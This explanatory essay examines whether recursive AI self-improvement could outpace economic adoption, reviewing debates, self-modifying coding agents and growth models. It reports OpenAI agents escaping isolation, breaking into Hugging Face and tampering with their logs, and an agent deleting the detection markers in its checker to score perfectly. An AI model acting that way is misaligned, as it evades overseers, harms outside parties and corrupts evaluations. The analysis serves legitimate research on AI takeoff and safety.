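The revenue figures bear on the claim that slow adoption would leave laboratories short of money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which higher economic output pays for more compute, which then improves AI further. But a laboratory gets paid when a customer buys access, which may be years before the customer has learned to use AI well. So far, laboratories' revenue has come well before the measured productivity gains. That can't continue indefinitely, since firms that never see a benefit will eventually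 cancel their subscriptions, but it gives the laboratories several years of funding. An electric motor manufacturer would have had to earn that funding one factory at a time.

### Which lags are visible, and which look shorter?

The wait between invention and first use looks much shorter for AI than for earlier technologies. Comin and Hobijn's average of 45 years covered technologies that somebody had to ship, build or install in each country, but a software company can give a new ability to customers it already has. OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that work continuously without being prompted, in September 2026. By December, subscribers to its $20-a-month plan worldwide had them, and they were on by default for large companies. Rules and local arrangements still cause some delay. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland could not use dots until December, and the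 payment service that lets an agent buy things works only in the United States.

Goldman Sachs survey data on small businesses show the lag between first use and intensive use. The share using AI rose from 56% to 86% in two years, but few had rebuilt their operations around it. They resemble the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts in place.

It is too early to tell whether the whole process of adopting AI will be quicker than electrification. In 1899, 17 years after Edison began selling power, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, executives were spending just under 4% of a standard working week with AI. Hours of use and motor capacity are very different measures, but the rough comparison suggests that AI reached a similar stage several times faster.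 The larger gains from electricity came two decades after 1899, once firms had put up new buildings. Most office work needs no new building, which should shorten the wait, but managers still have to decide who checks an AI's work and which jobs to redesign. The surveys give little sign that most of them have started.

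## How could self-improving AI avoid the wait for adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help build its successor, and a company that has just made one can put it to work on that job before it has a single customer. This is the basis of the claim that self-improvement bypasses adoption lags. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adoption lags arise mainly where a technology meets many outside users, each of whom has to pay for it, learn it and reorganise around it.
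2. AI R&D takes place in a few firms, is mostly digital, and has many results that a computer can measure.
3. Those firms can put an improved AI system to work on AI R&D almost as soon as it exists.
4. Therefore, many generations of AI could pass before the wider economy has absorbed the first.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) present much of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Some of its more than 20 authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have inside knowledge and a stake in the subject. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because this would give them a major advantage over competitors and because they know their own working routines better than anyone else's. The quick return to work applies only to software improvements, since better chips usually take years of manufacturing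 and construction.

The less time each generation of AI takes, the more generations fit into an adoption lag. Electric motors took about two decades after 1899 to reach half of factory drive capacity. In that time, a laboratory that needed a year for each generation would get through 20, and one that needed three months would get through 80. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can now take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again.

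Avoiding the wait for adoption would remove one obstacle to a hard takeoff, but it wouldn't guarantee that one would happen. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, 80 generations would add only about 21% in total, even without adoption delays.

### Which delays remain inside a laboratory?

The causes of delay that slowed electrification and medical AI apply very unevenly to a company that uses its own AI.

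| Cause of delay elsewhere | Inside an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Thousands of separate decisions to buy | Vanishes, because one management decides |
| Teaching each workplace to use the technology | Mostly vanishes, because engineers can copy a working agent and its instructions |
| Outside approval and liability | Mostly vanishes while the system stays in internal use |
| Old buildings and equipment | Partly applies: engineers can rewrite code quickly but cannot replace chips quickly |
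| Unwritten knowledge | Partly applies: the people who build the tools also know the work, but much of what they know is still in their heads |
| Unreliable results | Partly applies: tests catch many errors within minutes, but some appear only after a long experiment |
| Tasks that stay manual | Applies |

Reliability is less of a problem because failures do less harm. Suppose an agent proposes ten changes to a training program and only one helps. If an automatic test can pick out the good one, the laboratory keeps it and loses only the computing time spent on the other nine. A payroll department, by contrast, could not use a system that was wrong nine times out of ten. The test has to measure the right thing, though, and Chan and colleagues note that present systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to check.

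The manual tasks are harder to avoid. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a researcher with a promising idea who spends months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading management to provide compute to test it. AI could run far more versions of the experiment, but current models rarely come up with great ideas of this kind. If compute is scarce, managers still have to decide which projects get it, and those decisions involve office politics. A laboratory therefore has its own small adoption problem, limited to one organisation.

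### How internal deployment shortens the wait

Deploying a new model internally takes much less preparation than selling it. To sell it, a company has to set prices, support customers, guard against misuse by strangers and find enough chips to serve everyone. To use it internally, engineers can connect it to the scaffold that their existing agents use, which already gives access to the company's code and experiments, and staff can give it the previous model's jobs. Chan and colleagues quote a statement in which OpenAI reports using agents that run code for "training, evaluating, and securing future models".

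Outsiders see little of how AI companies use AI for their own R&D. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors".

Some internal agents did come to public attention in July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of them to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that an AI system can affect outsiders while its developer is still using it internally,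 before any customer has adopted it. It is not evidence that internal use speeds up AI R&D, because the agents were taking tests rather than doing research.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky: one project or many firms?

The idea that a small group could race ahead by improving its own tools predates today's laboratories. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

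Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its other tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. Engelbart had chosen the right technology early and had a skilled team working on this plan. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

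Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If the same is true of AI, a closed project will fall behind the open economy, and progress will be spread across many firms.

Yudkowsky thought an AI project's output would feed into its next round of work faster than Engelbart's did. Engelbart's software helped his engineers without changing them, whereas an AI project produces the engineer. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting a bond's payments after years of only collecting them. He also gave an early version of the bypass argument, saying that much of what slows human economies, such as poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, would not plausibly carry over to a single mind.

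Hanson replied that feedback loops are common and seldom explosive. Cheaper transport, for example, lets people trade over a wider area and specialise more, and some of them specialise in improving transport. He compared forecasts of an intelligence explosion to business plans in which sales are flat and then shoot upwards. He argued that very few companies grow that way, although anybody can build a model with that shape.

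At a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds its own deep insights to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson gave this a small chance but thought it was worth having people work on it. He says the scenario resembles "a super-villain comic book plot" in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). One team would have to discover an extremely powerful set of design innovations and keep them secret for long enough. Hanson says that in 60 years of AI research, high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance.

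Hanson better predicted how AI would be made. The leading developers are large companies, and Chan and colleagues say these companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes most of the companies' research as a grind for small and medium-sized gains, much like Hanson's thousands of small insights.

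But many of those gains now accumulate inside single companies, and AI might let a company supply the large community of tool builders by itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI R&D, if it costs about as much to run as it does today, one leading developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Engelbart had no comparable workforce, though copies of one model would probably have less varied ideas than millions of people and would be a poor substitute for outside users.

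The bypass argument does not require AI to be built by a small, isolated project, or any single project to win. If information leaks let rivals keep up with one another, as Hanson expects, several laboratories could advance together and leave hospitals and law firms just as far behind as a single leader would. Whether progress is concentrated in one project matters more for who ends up controlling powerful AI than for whether AI gets ahead of the economy.

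### Yudkowsky and Christiano: would the economy speed up first?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AI would have a large economic effect before it became powerful enough to transform or end the world. Christiano expected the economy to pass his doubling test for a slow takeoff, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay close to its usual trend until AI reached that point.

His main reason was that regulation and slow adoption can delay products without delaying research. Developers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that needed only an hour would hardly get it to patients sooner. An AI that could build houses would face the same legal barriers as human builders. He imagined a company developing technology that could produce a true self-driving car, but that ended the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He therefore expected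 research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale.

The general point is sound, because a laboratory can continue its research while it waits for permission to sell a product. But self-driving cars have turned out to be a poor example. Waymo's cars were already in service when Second Thoughts discussed them, though not on freeways or in snow.

Christiano doubted that regulation would hold back every industry in every country. AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels, power lines and mining equipment, and he thought at least one country would probably build them. He also argued that a prototype able to transform the world would have predecessors that could do nearly the same thing. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have taken off.

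Christiano's own scenario also ends quickly. He suggested that once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take only six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to no more than a year. He expected a gradual takeoff because he thought AI would already be useful in many industries and attracting enormous investment before this point.

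The argument from predecessors shows that weaker systems come first, but not how long before. Yudkowsky granted that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would precede AI that is great at it, but he thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds such a short gap unconvincing. Interns may do much of a laboratory's work and still need a brilliant professor for some problems, so an AI could plausibly do two thirds of the research without being able to do it all. In programming, at least, events have favoured Christiano. Coding assistants improved over several years, from tools he considered useless in 2021 to agents that now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, as Chan and colleagues report.

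Christiano also expected the industry to invest trillions of dollars before any takeoff, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. Investment has since risen much closer to what Christiano expected. But the surveys of firms have so far found little effect on output, as Yudkowsky expected. Ordinary adoption lags would produce the same result, so this finding is only weak evidence for his view of how AI research will go.

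Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were for some reason unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research, and then one day changed their minds. AI's abilities would grow for years without affecting the speed of research, and then affect it all at once. A laboratory that was slow to adopt its own tools might therefore have a later but more abrupt takeoff.

### Does invention need feedback from users?

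Kapoor and Narayanan think invention depends on feedback from the later stages of adoption and diffusion, so they deny that laboratories can get far ahead of the world. Second Thoughts interprets this to mean that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. It illustrates the value of real use with Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Engineers testing one car at a time would probably never have found this fault.

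Kapoor and Narayanan also distrust the measurements laboratories use in place of real work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam overemphasises knowledge of the law, and a lawyer needs many skills that are harder to test. They think the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. To go beyond what people already know, AI may also need experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and societies limit these for good reason.

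The wait for adoption is a strong objection to the idea that a laboratory could develop an excellent AI doctor or manager without outside use. It is a much weaker objection for AI R&D, where the laboratory is the user. If an agent writes training code that runs slowly, the engineers who asked for it may find out the same day. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can rapidly test changes to AI systems and identify which ones speed up their own progress, while advances in fields like biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback.

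Developers can also learn from real use long before a technology has spread through the economy. The honking problem showed up in one crowded parking lot. A company with a popular chatbot can collect complaints from millions of people within weeks, even if none of their employers has reorganised. So even when invention depends on feedback, it may have to wait only for the first users, which takes far less time than full diffusion.

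Second Thoughts mentions a more ambitious reply, that an AI with superhuman programming skills might have developed general abilities that let it master other fields with little feedback. This would make the objection much weaker. But the reply is speculative, and good test results are not enough to support it, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI can succeed on benchmarks without making people more productive in practice. If the abilities don't transfer, a laboratory could make very fast progress in programming, mathematics and AI research while its systems improved much more slowly at running a hospital ward.

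### Who pays for the compute?

A laboratory also depends on the outside world for money. Technologik argues that even if AI does most of the development work, training the best models will still take huge amounts of capital and compute. So far laboratories have had large reserves or investors willing to cover losses. Over a longer period they have to justify the spending, and one of the main ways is to sell AI that people use.

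The danger is greatest when a company orders compute before it knows how much customers will pay. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said he could not buy $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 on the assumption that growth would continue at tenfold a year, because the company would go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold or came a year late. Similarly, a company with revenue of $10 billion might commit to spending $100 billion the next year because it expects tenfold growth. If revenue grows only fivefold, the company is $50 billion short and must ask investors for the rest just after missing its forecast.

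Yudkowsky's point about regulation strengthens this objection, since a laboratory that cannot sell its products has less to spend on research. But it only has to sell some of them, and Yudkowsky himself named coding assistants as a product in a relatively unregulated industry. Revenue has also come well before measured productivity gains, and investors may not insist on present profits. Christiano predicted in 2021 that investors would finance AI research largely in the hope of future profits.

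A laboratory would also depend more on outside money in a longer takeoff. A software-driven intelligence explosion would by definition not need new chips, so the laboratory would only have to keep paying for electricity, staff and the computers it already had. With enough cash for a year, it could get through a six-month takeoff whatever its customers thought of its products. Over a ten-year takeoff, it would have to raise money many times, and investors would eventually want evidence that customers were benefiting.

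Adoption therefore matters mainly before a hard takeoff begins, because it affects how much compute a laboratory can afford. If customers cancelled their subscriptions and investors lost confidence, laboratories would have fewer chips on which to run experiments and AI researchers, which could delay or slow the takeoff. They would also find it harder to move chips from serving customers to research, because they would need the revenue more.

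## What would an AI change when it rewrites its own code?

In most programs, the code determines what the program can do, but most of what a language model knows is in its weights rather than in the code that runs it. How much an AI gains by rewriting itself therefore depends on which part it rewrites.

| Part | What it does | What rewriting it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Gives the model tools, memory and instructions | How well the system uses the model's existing abilities |
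| Running code | Does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output | Mostly speed and cost |
| Training code | Adjusts the weights during training | How much the next model learns from the same compute |
| Training data | Supplies the examples and tasks used in training | What the next model learns |
| Weights | Hold most of what the model has learned | Knowledge and ability |

If an AI finds a way to do the model's arithmetic in half the time, the weights stay the same. The change therefore adds no knowledge to the model, and the same input still gives essentially the same output. The speedup may still be valuable, because a laboratory could run about twice as many copies on the same chips.

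Changes to the scaffold can make a model much more useful without further training. A search tool lets it look up facts missing from its weights, and a tool for running tests lets it find its own mistakes, but the model still has to interpret the results.

In principle, an AI could edit its weights directly, since they are numbers in a file, but nobody knows which of the billions of numbers to change to make a model better at, say, designing experiments. Training finds useful changes automatically, so a substantially better successor usually needs more training.

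An agent can edit a scaffold and test the result within hours, while a large training run can take months. The quickest forms of self-improvement are therefore likely to leave out large training runs, even though these would change the model most.

### Seed AI and the Gödel machine

The idea of an AI that rewrites itself is older than language models. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a proposed system that could improve its own intelligence by redesigning its architecture as well as by learning new facts. Programmers would only have to build a first version good enough to improve its own design, and each version would then design the next. Any part of the program could change. The proposal best fits a program whose intelligence is mostly in its code. Such a program could use an improvement as soon as it had written it, without a training run first.

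*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a precise design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers also supply axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the machine's starting code and whatever they know about its surroundings. The axioms include a utility function that defines success and takes into account the computing resources used.

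The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources. The hardware stays fixed, and the original utility function determines what counts as an improvement.

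The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also have to ignore any rewrite whose proof took too long to find.

This second limit is severe for language models. A Gödel machine might prove that a sorted list lets it find an entry in fewer steps, because that follows from the definition of sorting. It is much harder to prove that a new search tool would help a language model fix more software bugs, because that depends on how the model uses the tool, which no known axioms describe.

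### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement.
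3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the changes. Later agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, try again if they had edited only the tests, and generate several solutions before choosing one.

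The underlying model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle rewrite its own training program, but they left this to future work because training a model takes so much compute.

The best agent did about as well as OpenHands, a human-designed, open-source agent that solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks using the same model. The new scaffold also worked with other models, raising the score from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only from 23% to 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

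To test whether self-improvement helped, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better agents made better changes, which is the feedback that seed AI requires. However, the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench and the simpler version about $10,000, so the comparison did not hold spending equal. The full run took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per agent with two being produced at a time.

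An AI can cheat on a test more easily than on a proof. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. The agent had not become more honest, but the system would have treated it as a good parent for later agents.

The gains in the main experiment were probably more genuine. The improvement step had access to SWE-bench's hidden tests, but a manual inspection found no sign that agents had copied answers into their code. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though the search had never used Polyglot.

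### Self-modifying agents in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would have missed that agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by scoring an agent partly on how well its descendants perform. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

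*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the Mendel Gödel Machine, it cites 78.3% on a test of the same name and 93.3% on Polyglot. These scores are much higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the systems ran on different models, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from self-modification.

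An experiment by Darzi and colleagues separates the two better. They started with a simple scaffold that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. They used it with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let a search program repeatedly change the scaffold. They then measured the results on tasks the search had not used.

The best search method raised GPT-4o's Polyglot score from 22.0% to 28.4% and Claude's from 57.4% to 65.2%. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the gains were 5.8 and 4.3 percentage points. But replacing GPT-4o with Claude, a model about a year newer, raised the Polyglot score by 35 points with no change to the scaffold, more than five times what GPT-4o gained from the search. A longer search might have found larger gains, but the comparison shows how much of an agent's ability can come from the trained model.

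The model and the checking program stayed fixed throughout this experiment. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another 2026 system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not. A better procedure could find good changes sooner or with fewer resources. But if the model stays fixed, the system is still searching for better ways to use the same model.

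Small searches of this kind are already cheap. The system in *Gödel Agent* (2024) made 30 changes to itself for about $15, though on easier tests than SWE-bench. So cost alone probably doesn't explain why such systems have not taken off.

### AlphaEvolve and the training code

Google's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, improves programs other than its own scaffold. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and a second program called an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best correct versions go into a database, which the models draw on for their next attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the models supplying the mutations.

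AlphaEvolve contributes to its own improvement indirectly. Google's Gemini models write its proposed changes, and some of those changes make Gemini's training more efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites Google's report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy piece of arithmetic on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

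A 23% speed-up in one kernel shortens a training run by much less than 23%. If the kernel accounted for 5% of the training time, for example, the run would be about 1% shorter. The speed-up would not improve Gemini itself unless Google used the saved time for more training or experiments.

People still choose AlphaEvolve's goal and decide how to score its results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using it for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. This is easier for a kernel, because a computer can measure its running time and check that its output is still correct.

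In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project gave an agent the code for training a small language model to edit, with one chip and about five minutes for each trial. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that worked together. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. The edits changed the trained model but not the agent making them, and the scoring method and the time allowed for each trial also stayed fixed.

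### Why do gains run out when only one part improves?

Some parts of an AI system have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency. Even a perfect version could only be twice as fast, however intelligent the AI that wrote it. Other parts can improve much more. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

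Even when AI can keep improving one part of a system without limit, further improvements to that part can eventually make little difference to the whole. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If every round of work halves the compute used by the second process, the total still never falls below 50 units.

| Rounds of improvement | Cost of first process | Cost of second process | Total cost | Efficiency gain in the round |
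|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.13 | 53.13 | 6% |

The AI doubles the efficiency of its process in each round, but the overall gain per round shrinks from 33% to 6%. After four rounds, the first process accounts for 94% of total resource use. More rounds could never bring the total below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double.

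Cunningham and colleagues write this relationship as 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, where *A* is overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. The same rule limits the gain from automating part of a worker's job. Here it means that progress could speed itself up for a while and then slow down, which they call a growth spurt. Someone who measured only the early rounds might mistake a growth spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

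The limit disappears if AI also learns to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently or finding better instructions for them. Designing new networks is harder because a design that works in a small trial may fail in a large one. A long acceleration would require AI to help with this work too.

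### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, compare AI R&D to picking apples. Each apple is a possible improvement. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower and can reach the whole tree. In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ).

Here λ is the share of apples that AI agents can reach. The amounts spent on people and AI agents are *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ, and the rates at which they find apples are *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ. The first term covers the apples that both can reach, and the second covers those that only people can reach.

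Suppose people have already picked half the apples at every height and the robot can reach 40% of the tree. It picks everything left on the lower branches, cutting the unpicked share from 50% to 30%. If people took a year to pick the first half, the robot has done about nine months of human work. A second identical robot would have nothing to pick. People can carry on, but they still need a year to halve the number of remaining apples.

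An AI that rewrites its own code gives progress a one-time jump, after which humans continue making improvements at the same rate as before. A better model can find further improvements, which causes another jump. If new models arrive often, the overall trend could look smooth, even if each model soon runs out of improvements to find.

Evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. In a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty found AI systems credited in only four recent records, and two AI contributions they examined each cut the time by about 1%. Muon, a training method that people invented during the competition, cut it by 21%, and other developers have since used it in much larger models. Karpathy's agent also made mostly small adjustments, although he had missed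 them.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that, by March 2026, AI could improve an already well-optimised program by as much as a professional could in about a week. Elsewhere they put it at around a month. Running the agent twice would not double the gain. Newer models may well do better, so these estimates could already be out of date.

The model leaves out some ways AI could do more, such as by speeding up people's own work or by making easy improvements that a human discovery has opened up. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow progress.

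The model represents self-improvement as apples that make the robot taller. Suppose one generation gains 10 centimetres of reach. If the improvements it then finds add only 8 centimetres for the next generation, and the pattern continues, growth fades out as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. If they add 12 centimetres, growth speeds up until the robot reaches a part of the tree with fewer apples. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just above the current AI's reach, which nobody can count in advance.

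The model also assumes that there are always plenty of robots. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption, so AI progress has to increase the number of AI workers. The paper distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces with a given amount of compute.

In Tadepalli's model, AI cannot sustain an acceleration only by learning to do more tasks or only by needing less compute to run. Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks, AI can do 50 of them, and a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 AI workers, or 20 for each of those 50 tasks. If AI learns to do 90 tasks but each worker needs as much compute as before, each task gets only about 11 workers. If each worker instead needs a tenth of the compute, the laboratory can run 10,000 of them, but people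 still have to do the other 50 tasks. An AI that only sped up the code it runs on would eventually have to wait for people to do the tasks it could not, and learning to do those tasks would usually take a better-trained model.

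## How strong must the feedback be for progress to accelerate?

An AI that helps build its successor does not automatically speed up progress. Each generation may do more research than the last, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later improvements take more work. Economists have a standard model for comparing these two effects, and several recent papers apply it to AI R&D. The simplest version of the model leaves out compute and data, so research labour is its only scarce input.

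### The model for human researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in the economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues use this version for AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures it by training compute. If models in 2025 need a third as much training compute as equally good models needed in 2024, software quality has tripled. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* rises, and *E* is the amount of research labour.

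The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

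The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

Suppose both exponents are 1 and a team of 1,000 people takes a year to double *A*. The same team would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. To keep doubling *A* every year, the laboratory would need 2,000 people in the second year and 4,000 in the third.

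Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. The same seems to be true of AI software when people do the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), that found past software progress did not make further progress easy enough for it to accelerate without some additional feedback.

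Better software does not create more human researchers. A laboratory may hire more people as it succeeds, but it has to find, train and pay them. Over much longer periods, though, better technology supported more people, who produced more ideas. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations for this feedback produce growth that keeps speeding up.

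### What full automation changes

Full automation would restore that link between technology and the number of researchers, and make it work much faster. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to run a million AI researchers. If better software halves the compute each one needs, the laboratory can run two million on the same chips. In the model, research labour then doubles whenever software quality doubles.

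Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is based on the price of running a language model of a given ability, which has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall.

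If *E* is proportional to *A*, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β),

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of software quality now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort.

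If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If both exponents are 1, *r* is 1 and software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, *r* is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Even in this last case, software quality eventually passes any given level, unlike in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains.

So full automation can cause an intelligence explosion only if *r* is also above 1, though Good thought automation would be enough. While people still do part of the work, *r* must be higher. Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r*, the returns to research, by two other numbers, which measure how much software improvements increase AI's abilities and how much those abilities increase total research effort. If a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by only 0.5%, because people still do many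 of the tasks, *r* must be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

### Estimates of *r*

The value of *r* is 1 if doubling research effort eventually doubles software quality, and 2 if it quadruples quality. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved.

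Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval for language models (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model and data) was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which both include values at which progress would fade.

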